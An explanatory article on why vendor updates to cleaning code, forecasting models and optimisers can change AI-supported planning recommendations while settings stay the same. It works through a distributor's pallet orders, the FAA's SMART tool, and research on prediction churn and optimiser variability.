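# Why a vendor software update can change an AI-supported planning recommendation when settings and approved process stay the same

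## What a planning tool consists of and what its settings control

A planning tool is vendor software that uses operational data to recommend a plan, such as a supplier order, a work schedule or a route. The recommendation is the plan or quantity the tool proposes before a person accepts or changes it. Settings are the values customers can see and change to influence the recommendation, such as a service level, a lead time or the weight of one cost against another. The approved process is the written, authorised way of producing a plan, including who checks it and which settings apply.

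Most of the processing that turns data into a recommendation happens in software that the vendor writes, often runs on its own servers, and replaces from time to time. A customer can therefore keep the same settings, follow the same process, and still get a different plan from the same records. How much that matters depends on which part of the software changed and what that part does.

### From the data feed to the screen

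A hypothetical distributor buys one product by the case and places one order a week. The planning tool's recommendation for this week's order starts with data feeds, the automatic connections that supply the tool with records such as stock, sales or capacity. This distributor has one feed for past sales, one for warehouse stock and one for goods on their way from the supplier.

Raw records contain gaps, duplicates and odd values, so the tool cleans them next, and this step can change the result. Suppose the product was out of stock for a week last spring, so the sales record for that week shows zero. If the cleaning code keeps the zero, it looks as if nobody wanted the product that week, but the code may instead treat the week as missing and fill in an estimate. The distributor will seldom know which method was used.

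The cleaned records go to the forecasting model, which estimates future demand, duration or load from past data. The vendor obtained the model's internal values by fitting it to old records. One such value might be the weight given to last week's sales relative to sales in the same week a year ago. For the distributor, the model produces the expected demand per week and its typical forecast error.

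A planning tool has to turn a forecast of how much customers will probably want into a decision about how much to buy. For one product from one supplier, a short formula is enough, which planners call an ordering rule. When many products must share limited space on a lorry, or many flights must share limited airspace, the tool needs an optimiser, a component that searches for the cheapest or best plan that satisfies the constraints.

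In some tools, a language model, a program that generates text, presents the result of this calculation to the planner. It may only put the result into words, or it may also answer questions about the plan or advise the planner to accept it. If it answers questions or gives advice, a change in its wording can change what the distributor buys even though the proposed quantity is the same.

The last part is the screen, which also has some influence because it rounds and sorts numbers and highlights only some lines. The planner then accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means changing it before anyone carries it out.

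### The ten-pallet order

The distributor orders once a week, and the supplier delivers one week after each order, a delay called the lead time. Next week's order will therefore arrive two weeks from today. Until then, the distributor can sell only its present stock, the goods in transit and today's order, so together these must cover two weeks of demand.

The forecast is 1,000 cases a week, or 2,000 for the two weeks. A stock of exactly 2,000 would run out about half the time, because demand exceeds an unbiased forecast about as often as it falls short. The distributor therefore needs a margin, and its size depends on how large the forecast errors tend to be. The weekly errors have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 150 cases. If they follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve, demand falls within 150 cases of the forecast in about two weeks out of three.

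Over two weeks, a high week and a low week partly cancel, so the spread grows by a factor of the square root of two, to about 212 cases. This assumes that the misses in the two weeks are independent. If the two misses were always the same size and in the same direction, the spread would double to 300 cases and the order would be one pallet larger.

The distributor has set a service level of 95%, meaning that it wants its stock to last through the two weeks 95 times in 100. On the normal curve, 95% of outcomes lie below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations, and that multiplier is the service factor. The ordering rule puts the pieces together:

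Target stock = 2 × 1,000 + 1.645 × 150 × √2 = 2,349 cases

The distributor has 1,400 cases on hand and in transit, so it needs 949 more. The supplier ships full pallets of 100 cases, so the tool rounds up and recommends ten pallets, or 1,000 cases.

| Quantity in the calculation | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Service level | 95% | Settings |
| Lead time and order interval | One week each | Settings |
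| Pallet size | 100 cases | Settings |
| Weekly forecast | 1,000 cases | Forecasting model |
| Weekly forecast error | 150 cases | Forecasting model |
| Service factor and the √2 | 1.645 and 1.414 | Ordering rule |
| Stock on hand and in transit | 1,400 cases | Data feeds |

The distributor can see and change only the three rows of settings. The two largest numbers in the calculation, 2,000 cases of expected demand and 1,400 cases of existing stock, do not come from those settings.

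### What the settings fix

The dependence is easy to write down. Let R be the recommendation, D the data that reach the tool, S the settings, and V the list of component versions in use, where a version is one definite state of the cleaning code, the forecasting model, the ordering rule or optimiser, the language model and the screen. Then

R = F(D, S, V)

where F stands for running the whole chain. Opened up for the distributor, the chain has three calculating steps:

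records = clean(D)

forecast = model(records, S)

order = rule(forecast, records, S)

Settings enter the later steps as inputs. They do not determine which cleaning code, which model or which rule does the work; V determines that, and V is in the vendor's hands. Holding S still therefore fixes one of the three arguments and leaves the other two free to move. (Even with all three fixed, a component that draws random numbers can give slightly different results from run to run.)

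The settings still matter. If the distributor raises the service level from 95% to 99%, the service factor becomes 2.326, the target rises to 2,493 cases and the order grows to eleven pallets. But the software determines how the tool uses each setting. In stock planning, "95% service" can also mean that the distributor ships 95% of the cases its customers ask for, a share planners call the fill rate. This standard is far easier to meet, because a fortnight that ends 30 cases short counts as a failure if stock has to last the whole period but barely lowers the fill rate. For this distributor, a service factor of about 0.385 would be enough, so the target would drop to roughly 2,080 cases and the tool would recommend seven pallets. If the vendor switched the tool to the fill-rate meaning, the recommended order would therefore fall by three pallets, while the settings page would still show 95%.

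The tool can also change without an immediate change in the order. Any need above 900 cases and up to 1,000 rounds up to ten pallets, so the calculated need can shift by dozens of cases while the order on the screen stays the same. The shift may become visible only weeks later, when the stock level puts the need close to a multiple of 100.

### An update and a change in the world

A recommendation should change when conditions change. Suppose a large customer closes and demand falls by 200 cases a week. Once the forecast has caught up, it is 800 cases a week and the target is 1,949. With the same 1,400 cases in hand, the tool correctly recommends an order of six pallets. If a new forecasting model put demand at 800 while customers went on buying 1,000, the tool would also recommend six pallets. The order would look the same on the screen, but the distributor would have about an even chance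 of running out within the two weeks.

The notation separates them. Write D₀ and V₀ for last week's data and versions, D₁ and V₁ for this week's. The whole change in the recommendation is F(D₁, S, V₁) − F(D₀, S, V₀), and it splits into two parts:

effect of new data = F(D₁, S, V₀) − F(D₀, S, V₀)

effect of the update = F(D₁, S, V₁) − F(D₁, S, V₀)

Both parts contain F(D₁, S, V₀), the result of running this week's data through last week's software. A customer who cannot produce that figure sees only the total change and has to guess how much came from the data and how much from the software. The effect of new data can also differ from the effect of real changes in the world, because D is a record that can be late or wrong, as when a stock feed omits a warehouse.

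### SMART, a planning tool in live use

In autumn 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) nationwide. Its vendor is a relatively small company, Air Space Intelligence. The company had already made AI-enhanced software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, as Texas Public Radio reported at the launch in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

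SMART has recognisable versions of most stages of the distributor's tool, at a very different scale. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that it uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The software predicts where traffic will bunch up and suggests routes and departure times that would avoid the bunching. According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, SMART uses predictive machine learning and not generative AI, which would mean that it has no language-model stage. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI". Even without a language model, a forecasting model can suggest a different route after an update.

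Specialists near Washington analyse SMART's output and forward suggestions to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying at the launch that its staff review every recommendation. This review is a safeguard against an absurd route, but a weaker one against a plausible route that is worse than the one last month's software would have found, because the reviewer sees only the new route.

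Changing data makes such a difference even harder to notice. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet from before the launch, describes forecasts and recommendations that update continuously as conditions change through the day. A recommendation that differs from the morning's is therefore normal and gives nobody a reason to suspect the software. The supply of data may also change. When the FAA announced the contract in June 2026, it described SMART as an enhancement within a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, whose data SMART would use. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the larger system was still in development, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

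Bedford also told the lawmakers about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather information showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. He offered this as an argument for SMART, whose predictive weather data he thought could have helped planners find routes around the storm. He may be right, but the case equally illustrates that any planning tool, including SMART, can make a bad recommendation even when its software has not changed, if the data it receives are out of date.

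SMART's performance is disputed. The FAA began limited use around Washington on 21 September and extended the tool to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November. AVweb reports that by then the agency credited it with helping to find new routes for 180 flights, which on average saved 10 minutes each and used almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. These are the FAA's own figures. They work out to fewer than four flights a day and cover whatever versions were running in those seven weeks. House Democrats objected that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period and asked for the performance data behind it. According to Davis, officials had said that testing, training and assessments preceded the expansion. MeriTalk reports that Bedford told the subcommittee that validation with airlines was still under way, and that he named no benchmarks when a member pressed him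 for those that would show SMART was ready to expand.

On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country for several hours. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that the timing drew suspicion to the new software, but government officials and the vendor denied a link. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford said on 1 December that a technician working for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas and did not know that the fibre line he was connecting to had a fault. Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals that shut the network down. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent line upgrade. On either account, the problem arose in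 the communications network, not in the planning tool that had changed most visibly that week.

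## How a retrained or replaced forecasting model changes the plan

The distributor's ten-pallet order depends on the forecasting model's expected weekly demand and typical forecast error. A vendor can change both while the settings stay the same. It may retrain the model on newer or different data, or replace the algorithm that turns past sales into a forecast. If the tool chooses among several algorithms for each product, the vendor may also change how it chooses.

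### Retraining, replacement and selection

Retraining keeps the model's method but changes its internal values. Suppose the distributor's model forecasts sales as a weighted average of last week's sales and sales in the same week a year ago. Those were 900 and 1,100 cases, so with equal weights the forecast is 1,000. If retraining raises the weight on last week's sales from 0.5 to 0.7, the forecast becomes 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 1,100 = 960, from the same records.

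The cause of such a shift may lie outside the product's own history. A traditional "local" model has separate internal values for each product. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, studies "global" models, which learn from thousands of products at once. In a slightly simplified version of his notation, with Yᵢ for the sales history of product i and Y for all the histories together:

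local forecast for product i = F(Yᵢ, θᵢ)

global forecast for product i = F(Y, Θ)

The model uses the same internal values, Θ, to forecast every product. Unusual sales of some products can change Θ at the next retraining, and so change the forecast for another product whose own sales were normal. The distributor might not find the reason by studying that product's sales alone.

A new algorithm may be able to use more or less past data than the old one. Google Cloud's *The AI.FORECAST function* describes a forecasting command in BigQuery, the company's data-analysis service. In October 2026 the command offered two versions of Google's TimesFM forecasting model. Version 2.5 can use up to 15,360 past data points, while version 3.0, then in preview, uses only the most recent 2,048. The difference doesn't matter for weekly sales, since 2,048 weeks is 39 years. But for hourly electricity load,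 15,360 points cover 640 days and 2,048 cover only 85. An energy planner who moved to the newer version would get a January forecast made without the previous January's load data.

Customers can name the TimesFM version in their query, but for a single series they can leave it out and get the default. The default was 2.5 in both July and October 2026, but between those months Google Cloud removed version 2.0 from the list of supported models and added 3.0. According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes*, the underlying service updates itself to the latest release, and customers cannot go back to an earlier one.

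The rule for picking a model is the least visible of the three. *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) notes that new observations change only the model's internal values in some forecasting methods, while in others they also change which model the tool selects. New internal values usually move the forecast a little, but a switch to another model can make it jump, because two models with nearly equal track records may produce different forecasts for next week.

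Suppose the distributor's tool tests algorithms A and B on four recent weeks. A misses by 60, 60, 60 and 300 cases, and B misses by 140 every time. A's average miss is 120, so the tool uses A. If the vendor switches to root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight by squaring them before averaging, A's error is 159 and B's is 140, so the tool switches to B. The algorithms and sales records haven't changed, and a vendor might fairly describe the update as an improved accuracy measure.

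### The eight-pallet order

After an update, the hypothetical distributor's new model forecasts 960 cases a week, with a claimed weekly error of 100. The settings, the ordering rule and the 1,400 cases on hand and in transit have not changed.

| Step | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly forecast | 1,000 | 960 |
| Claimed weekly error | 150 | 100 |
| Expected demand over two weeks | 2,000 | 1,920 |
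| Margin (1.645 × error × √2) | 349 | 233 |
| Target stock | 2,349 | 2,153 |
| Need after subtracting 1,400 | 949 | 753 |
| Order in full pallets | 10 | 8 |
| Stock available for the two weeks | 2,400 | 2,200 |

The forecast fell by 4%, but the order fell by 20%. This is partly because the order is the target minus 1,400 cases, so a modest change in the target makes a proportionally larger change in the order. The lower forecast accounts for only 80 of the 196 cases by which the target fell. The other 116 come from the smaller reported forecast error, a number that many planners never look at. Either change alone would have cut the order by one pallet.

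The model's accuracy determines whether eight pallets are enough. If weekly demand really averages 960 cases with a standard deviation of 100, then 2,200 cases exceed expected two-week demand by 280. That is 1.98 standard deviations of two-week demand, so the distributor will have enough stock for the two weeks about 98 times in 100. In that case, the update has saved two pallets of stock without worsening service.

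Now suppose that customers go on buying 1,000 cases a week with a spread of 150. Two-week demand then averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 212. The old order would have covered it with probability

P(demand ≤ 2,400) = Φ((2,400 − 2,000) / 212) = Φ(1.89) ≈ 97%

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The new order covers it with probability

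P(demand ≤ 2,200) = Φ((2,200 − 2,000) / 212) = Φ(0.94) ≈ 83%

The risk of running out has risen from about one fortnight in 33 to one in six. The settings page still shows 95% because that figure is a target, which the tool meets according to its own estimates of demand and error. Rounding up to whole pallets happens to lower the risk somewhat this week. A target of 2,153 gives 76% cover when the need is an exact number of pallets, and at most about 88% when rounding up adds nearly a whole pallet.

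The forecast error a vendor claims can easily be too low. If the vendor measures it on the same weeks used to fit the model, it will be lower than the error on future weeks, because the model has already been adjusted to match those results. Measuring it over a trial period that happened to be calm has the same effect.

Even a correct improvement can upset a plan if the customer has adjusted the settings to compensate for the old model's errors. If the old model always forecast too low, for example, the distributor might have raised its service level to 99% to make up for it. A new model that correctly forecasts 1,000 cases would then produce a target of 2,493, which is 144 more than the distributor needs for the 95% service level it wants. Sift, which sells fraud scores, describes a similar problem in its post *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* Its customers build their operations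 around the scores, and most of their uses are sensitive to shifts in how the scores are distributed, so even an improved model can disrupt them.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

A vendor that replaces a model usually has evidence that the new one is more accurate. Even if that evidence is sound, the new model may get many cases wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call these negative flips.

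Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, gave the problem an early formulation, using models that sort cases into classes. They defined churn as the share of cases on which two models give different answers. With N cases, where xᵢ is the input of case i, yᵢ is its correct answer, and 1[...] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise:

churn = (1/N) Σ 1[new(xᵢ) ≠ old(xᵢ)]

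Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate (NFR), which counts only the harmful changes:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The gain in accuracy equals the share of newly right cases minus the share of newly wrong ones, so it doesn't show how large either share is. Cormier and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right in 90% of cases and a successor that is right in 91%. For 1,000 products, that same one-point gain could come with anything from 1% churn, if ten products become newly right and nothing else changes, to 19% churn, if 100 become newly right and 90 newly wrong.

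A customer with both sets of outputs can compute churn on the day of the update, because it doesn't require knowing which outputs were correct. To compute the negative flip rate, the customer has to wait until the real demand is known or use old cases whose outcomes are on record.

Real updates fall well between the best and worst cases, but not always near the best. Yan and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, did something similar with language models. They trained an old and a new version of the same base model for a task, using an identical procedure, and compared the answers case by case. The language-model figures below come from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding. The last column is calculated from the other three.

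| Update | Accuracy, old to new | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, same network trained twice (Yan and colleagues) | 69.76% to 69.71% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 (Yan and colleagues) | 69.76% to 74.15% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 72.74% to 72.91% | 10.27% | 10.44% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 32.38% to 69.76% | 2.47% | 39.85% |

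The first row shows that even routine retraining can change which cases a model gets wrong. The network's design and the training data were the same both times, and accuracy was practically equal, but on more than six photographs in a hundred the first model was right and the second was wrong. Training a neural network usually begins from random internal values, and different starting values lead to models that make different mistakes. Even when Yan and colleagues started both versions from the same pretrained network and fitted them to a collection of wildlife photographs, 7.77% of cases were newly wrong.

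According to *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024), a typical problem has a set of models with almost the lowest achievable average error, and these models give different predictions for individual cases. An update may replace one of these models with another, which can change individual predictions but barely changes the average error.

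Echterhoff and colleagues conclude from their results that updates with small accuracy gains tend to have more negative flips. The Phi comparison needs care, however, because Phi 1 got only a third of the questions right and so had few correct answers to lose. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, avoid this problem by dividing the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right. By their definition, the rate is 14.1% for the Llama update and 7.6% for the Phi update. This narrows the gap from a factor of four to less than two, so a customer who asks a vendor for a negative flip rate should also ask which definition the vendor uses.

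These experiments use photographs and test questions, which have one correct answer. A demand forecast is nearly always off by some amount, so the size of the error matters. *MUSCLE* reports one result scored by degree, for dialogue summaries rated on their word overlap with a reference summary. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, the average score rose slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, while 49% of the individual summaries scored lower than before. That count includes tiny drops, so it overstates the harm, but an update that improves the average may still make almost half of the individual results worse.

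For numerical outputs, *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) measured churn as the average absolute difference between the predictions of two retrained copies of the same model. A customer can also choose a criterion for judging an order right or wrong. If the distributor calls an order right when stock lasts the two weeks, the update makes the order newly wrong whenever demand is between 2,200 and 2,400 cases. With demand unchanged, that happens in about 14 fortnights out of 100. The update can't make an order newly right by this criterion, because a smaller order never covers more demand. Any benefit of the update comes from holding less stock, which a fair comparison also has to count.

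### What vendors can do about newly wrong cases

A vendor has some control over how many cases flip. Keeping the old model would prevent any newly wrong cases, as Yan and colleagues note, but it would also prevent any improvement. Practical methods compromise by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In the ResNet-18 experiment, this reduced newly wrong cases from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Cormier and colleagues tried a related method on three datasets with three kinds of model, where the later version had more training examples and input variables than the earlier one. Churn fell in all nine combinations, generally by about 20% and in one by 46%, with little effect on accuracy.

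For the Llama update, Echterhoff and colleagues cut negative flips by 40% while raising accuracy to 79.53%. They suspect that the new model benefited from combining what both versions had learned. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer negative flips on two image benchmarks without loss of overall accuracy, although it warns that protecting old classes too strongly can leave the model poor at new ones. A planning vendor may be unable to avoid all disruption when it improves a model, but it can try to limit it, and the customer may reasonably ask whether it did.

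Predicting which cases will flip is harder. Sheng and Lu tested a range of possible warning signs on language-model updates, such as low confidence or a large shift between the two versions' probabilities, and found that none was best for every task or every update. The old model's low confidence did not fully account for the flips, so checking only its low-confidence recommendations would miss some. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports better results on chemistry data with a simpler method, which is to train one extra copy of the model on a resampled version of the data and see where the two disagree. On all eight datasets, this ranked the predictions at risk from retraining better than the model's own uncertainty did. A vendor can carry out the extra training run, but a customer usually cannot.

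### How often a forecasting model needs retraining

Each retraining can change the forecasts, so it matters whether frequent retraining has any benefit. Zanotti tested this with ten global models on sales and other time series from three forecasting competitions, including 28,298 daily series from Walmart stores and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online retailers. A few models ran on only some of the data. He varied the interval between retrainings from one week to one year, the length of the test. To measure stability, he compared forecasts for the same future date made at two successive times and calculated the difference as a percentage of their average. By that measure, a move from 1,000 to 960 is a change of 4.1%.

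Most of the global models gave equally stable or more stable forecasts when he retrained them less often. Their accuracy declined by less than 5% even with no retraining for the whole year. The estimates of uncertainty were more sensitive to an outdated model, although the loss was typically below 2% when the intervals between retraining were moderately longer. This difference matters to the distributor because its margin depends on the estimated error.

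An earlier study of the same retail data, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), found that the best retraining interval for ordinary forecasts was three to four weeks for Walmart and eight to ten weeks for the online retailers. For estimates of uncertainty, it was about two weeks for Walmart and four for the online retailers. The two studies suggest that a vendor who retrains a global model every few days may be making its customers' plans less stable for very little benefit.

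Studies disagree somewhat about what planners lose by keeping forecasts stable. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) argues that there is an inherent trade-off in most settings, because a planner who leaves a forecast alone avoids the cost of revising plans but forgoes the benefit of new information. Zanotti found this trade-off for exponential smoothing, a local method, whose forecasts on the Walmart data became steadier but less accurate the longer he went without retraining it. The trade-off was much milder for global models. How often to retrain therefore depends on the type of model, which a settings page seldom shows. Neither study examined how the forecasts affected orders, and Zanotti kept each algorithm fixed, so his reassuring accuracy figures do not apply to an update that replaces the algorithm.

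### Updates that failed quietly and one that failed openly

SAP, a large maker of business software, has documented a case in which a commercial planning product still produced forecasts after an upgrade, but some of them were wrong. *UDF Forecast is unexpected for Promotional Offer after system upgrade* concerns unified demand forecast (UDF), the component that forecasts demand for retailers. SAP writes that forecasting "is yielding incorrect results for Promotional Offer(s) after system upgrade". The rest of the note is behind a customer login, and the symptom alone does not show whether a model, its data or something else in the upgrade was at fault. Such an error is harder to notice in a promotion, because demand during an offer is supposed to look unusual and a planner has less sense of what the number should be.

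An update to another SAP product caused an obvious failure. SAP's *IBP*, a note on its Integrated Business Planning software, reports that after release 2508 forecasting jobs failed if they used forecast model assignments, which link products to particular forecasting models. A failed job may be a serious nuisance on a busy morning, but the planner learns of it at once and can fall back on last week's figures or a manual order. The distributor with the eight-pallet order gets no such warning, because its job finishes on time and produces a plausible number.

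A model update may change little that customers can see. Coveo, which sells search and product-suggestion software for online shops, gives an example. Its software suggests products to shoppers and does not plan orders, but the same kind of change applies. In its notice of a new version of its models, Coveo tells customers that their strategies and interfaces "all remain the same" and calls the migration "a model-level change". But Coveo now trains each strategy separately, and suggestions based on a shopper's history also draw on purchase and view data. One strategy, "Buy again", is not yet available in the new version.

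Coveo is handling the change well. It made the new models available in the first quarter of 2026 and will end support for the old ones on 25 February 2027. Customers make the switch themselves, and in the meantime they can run both versions side by side and send part of their traffic to each to compare them. A planning customer can cite Coveo's notice as a precedent if a vendor says that this cannot be done.

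A vendor's product can also run two models at once. In a notice dated 29 September, Mapp, which supplies product recommendations to fashion retailers, announced that its software had been using an outdated recommendation model for unknown users and for those on their first page view. Mapp fixed the fault and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Even when a vendor says that "version 5 is live", some recommendations, including the one in question, may therefore still come from an older model. A bug fix can then change those recommendations as much as a planned release can.

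### Traces of the change and records to request

The order alone is a poor sign that the model has changed, because orders vary from week to week with stock and a drop from ten pallets to eight would not be unusual. The forecast and its error estimate are far more informative, provided that the distributor stores them every week along with the order.

The claimed error is especially useful evidence because it should change slowly. Suppose the tool calculates it over the past 52 weeks, so each new week of sales replaces only one old week. For the figure to fall from 150 to 100 in one step, the forecast for the dropped week must have been off by more than 800 cases. If the distributor had no such week, something other than new sales lowered the figure, most likely a change in the model or in how the vendor measures error.

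When forecasts for dozens of unrelated products shift on the same date and no holiday, price change or shortage connects them, the software is the most likely cause. The pattern of shifts may indicate what the vendor did but can't confirm it, because altered data can produce the same symptoms.

| Change by the vendor | Likely trace in the customer's records | Record to request from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
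| Retraining | Small shifts in many forecasts on one date | Date of training, and the period and products that the training data cover |
| Replaced algorithm | New seasonal shape, or a step in the claimed errors | Name and version of the algorithm, how much history it reads, and how the vendor measures its error |
| Altered picking rule | Large jumps for some products and none for others | Algorithm chosen for each product before and after, and the measure and trial period behind the choice |

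For any of these changes, the most valuable record is a list of both models' forecasts for the customer's own products, made from the same data. It gives the distributor F(D₁, S, V₀), the result of running this week's data through last week's software, and provides the data for a paired test. By comparing the forecasts of 1,000 and 960 and the errors of 150 and 100, the distributor can work out in a few minutes why its order fell by two pallets. The vendor should also say which weeks of sales it used to measure the error of 100. If the model had already been trained on those weeks, the distributor has good reason to put 150 back into the calculation, which would bring the order to nine pallets even with the lower forecast.

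## How a new optimiser version chooses a different plan

The distributor's ten-pallet and eight-pallet orders came from a formula, which gives only one answer for a given set of numbers. Larger planning problems need an optimiser, which stops when it finds a plan that is good enough. A new version may stop at a different plan even if the forecast, stock records and settings are unchanged.

Suppose the distributor must also decide each week whether its North or South depot will serve each of 20 customers. There are 2²⁰ ways to do this, just over a million, and with 200 customers no computer could list them all. Some quantities, such as the number of lorries, have to be whole numbers, while others, such as litres of fuel, can take any value. Mathematicians call a problem with both kinds of quantity a mixed-integer problem.

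### How the optimiser searches

The usual method is branch and bound, which Gurobi, the maker of a widely used optimiser, describes in its introduction *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*. The optimiser first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement, which is much easier. For the distributor, the cheapest answer might then cost 98,500 dollars and send 5.7 lorries from North. Nobody can send 5.7 lorries, but the cost is useful because no plan that meets the requirement can cost less.

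Next, the optimiser splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 5 lorries from North and one with at least 6. Every real plan belongs to one of them. The optimiser solves each branch, again ignoring the remaining whole-number requirements, and finds that the cheapest answer costs 100,000 in the first and 100,200 in the second. Any real plan must therefore cost at least 100,000, and this figure is the bound. As the optimiser keeps splitting, the bound tends to rise, and some branches produce plans that use only whole numbers. The optimiser keeps the cheapest such plan so far and drops any branch that cannot contain a cheaper one.

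Several techniques shorten the search. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. For example, if the distributor needed 15 lorries and its three hauliers had only 7, 3 and 5, every lorry would have to go out, and presolve could remove that decision from the problem. Cutting planes are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any real plans. Heuristics are quick attempts to find a real plan early, for example by rounding. Developers keep changing these techniques to save time. Gurobi, for instance, advertised a faster core in version 13.0, particularly for difficult mixed-integer problems. A faster optimiser often takes a different route through the branches.

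### Two plans that both count as optimal

The optimiser rarely searches until it has found the cheapest plan and proved that nothing beats it. It stops when the optimality gap is small enough:

optimality gap = |bound − plan cost| / |plan cost|

Suppose the distributor's vendor allows a gap of 1%. The old version tries the branch with at least 6 lorries first and finds a plan that costs 100,300. The gap is 300 / 100,300, or 0.30%, so the optimiser stops and reports the plan as optimal. The new version tries the other branch first and finds a plan that costs 100,700. Its gap is 0.70%, so the optimiser also stops and reports that plan as optimal. With this bound, it would have stopped at any plan costing up to 101,010.

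The planner sees both plans labelled "optimal", and they differ in cost by only 0.4%. But the new plan sends at least one fewer lorry from North, so several customers may now get their goods from the South warehouse's stock, on a different day.

The allowed gap is only an upper limit. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that the final gap can be much smaller, because it shrinks in jumps. Sometimes the optimiser finds the cheapest plan early and spends the rest of the run proving it is the cheapest. The plan at 100,300 may be the cheapest, but neither version has proved it.

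Even with an allowed gap of zero, the optimiser may have more than one plan to choose from. For example, if two neighbouring customers place identical orders, it can swap their depots without changing the cost. A zero gap can also take far longer to reach, and it can cause problems because computers round numbers in their calculations. Gurobi therefore recommends a small positive gap for real applications.

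### Why a small change can redirect the search

Gurobi designs its optimiser to be deterministic, which means the same problem and parameters give the same result on the same computer with the same version. If any of these changes, the result may change too. Even listing the customers in a different order can lead to a different plan. A vendor could therefore change the recommendation by rewriting the code that prepares the problem, without changing the optimiser.

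Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, explain why such trivial changes matter. An optimiser constantly makes choices, such as which quantity to split on next. It scores each candidate and takes the best, but candidates often tie, and then it commonly takes the first on the list. A new order can therefore change the choice, and the rest of the search may follow a different course. Slight differences in how computers round decimals can also create or break ties.

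Hardware can have a large effect for this reason. Lodi and Tramontani describe a sports-scheduling problem that IBM's CPLEX optimiser solved on a Linux computer in 2,731 calculation steps, without branching. On another type of computer, the same version needed 1,426 branches and 122,948 steps. A planning vendor that moves its service to new servers may therefore change some plans without releasing new software.

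Lodi and Tramontani also ran CPLEX twice on a large collection of problems, changing only the random seed, a number that affects how the optimiser breaks ties. The search took a different path in 2,264 of 3,121 problems, and in 235 of the 236 hardest. In a test closer to a software update, they switched off one kind of cutting plane, and the path changed in 1,406 of 3,136 problems. Without these cutting planes, CPLEX was at least 10% faster on 395 problems and at least 10% slower on 370.

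These figures describe the optimiser's route and the time it takes, not the final plan. Different routes often lead to the same plan, so the share of changed plans must be lower, but the experiments don't show by how much.

Tolerances can also cause differences between versions. An optimiser accepts a plan that breaks a constraint by a tiny amount, because rounding makes exact compliance impossible to check. If the distributor's lorries can only just carry the week's orders, whether the optimiser finds a plan may depend on where in the search it meets a tiny excess over capacity. A reply in the forum thread *Hidden feasibilityTol during solve, more strict than default?* warns that results for such borderline problems can change arbitrarily with the version number. After an update, the optimiser might report that no plan is possible, although the previous version found one for the same orders.

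### When the clock decides

Many planning jobs have to finish by a certain time. If the optimiser reaches its time limit, it returns the best plan it has found so far, so anything that affects its speed can affect the plan. Gurobi warns that even identical runs may give different results under a time limit, because a busy computer gets less done in the same time. It offers a limit on computing work as a deterministic alternative.

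Solving times can vary widely. In an experiment that Lodi and Tramontani report, researchers solved each of 67 problems 100 times, changing only the order of its variables and constraints. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest for the problem that varied least and 915 times as long for the one that varied most, which is the difference between one minute and about 15 hours. In Lodi and Tramontani's own seed test, 52 problems finished within the limits of 10,000 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory with one seed but not with the other.

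SAP reports in *Multi-Stage Inventory Optimization Algorithm jobs taking longer time after upgrade to 2505* that jobs in its planning software that set stock levels across several stages of a supply chain took much longer after the upgrade to release 2505. It doesn't mention any change in the recommended stock levels. If a customer's job had a time limit, the slower run might have returned a less thoroughly optimised plan, but this is an inference. Without a limit, the job might have produced the same plan later.

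### A conservation plan seven years later

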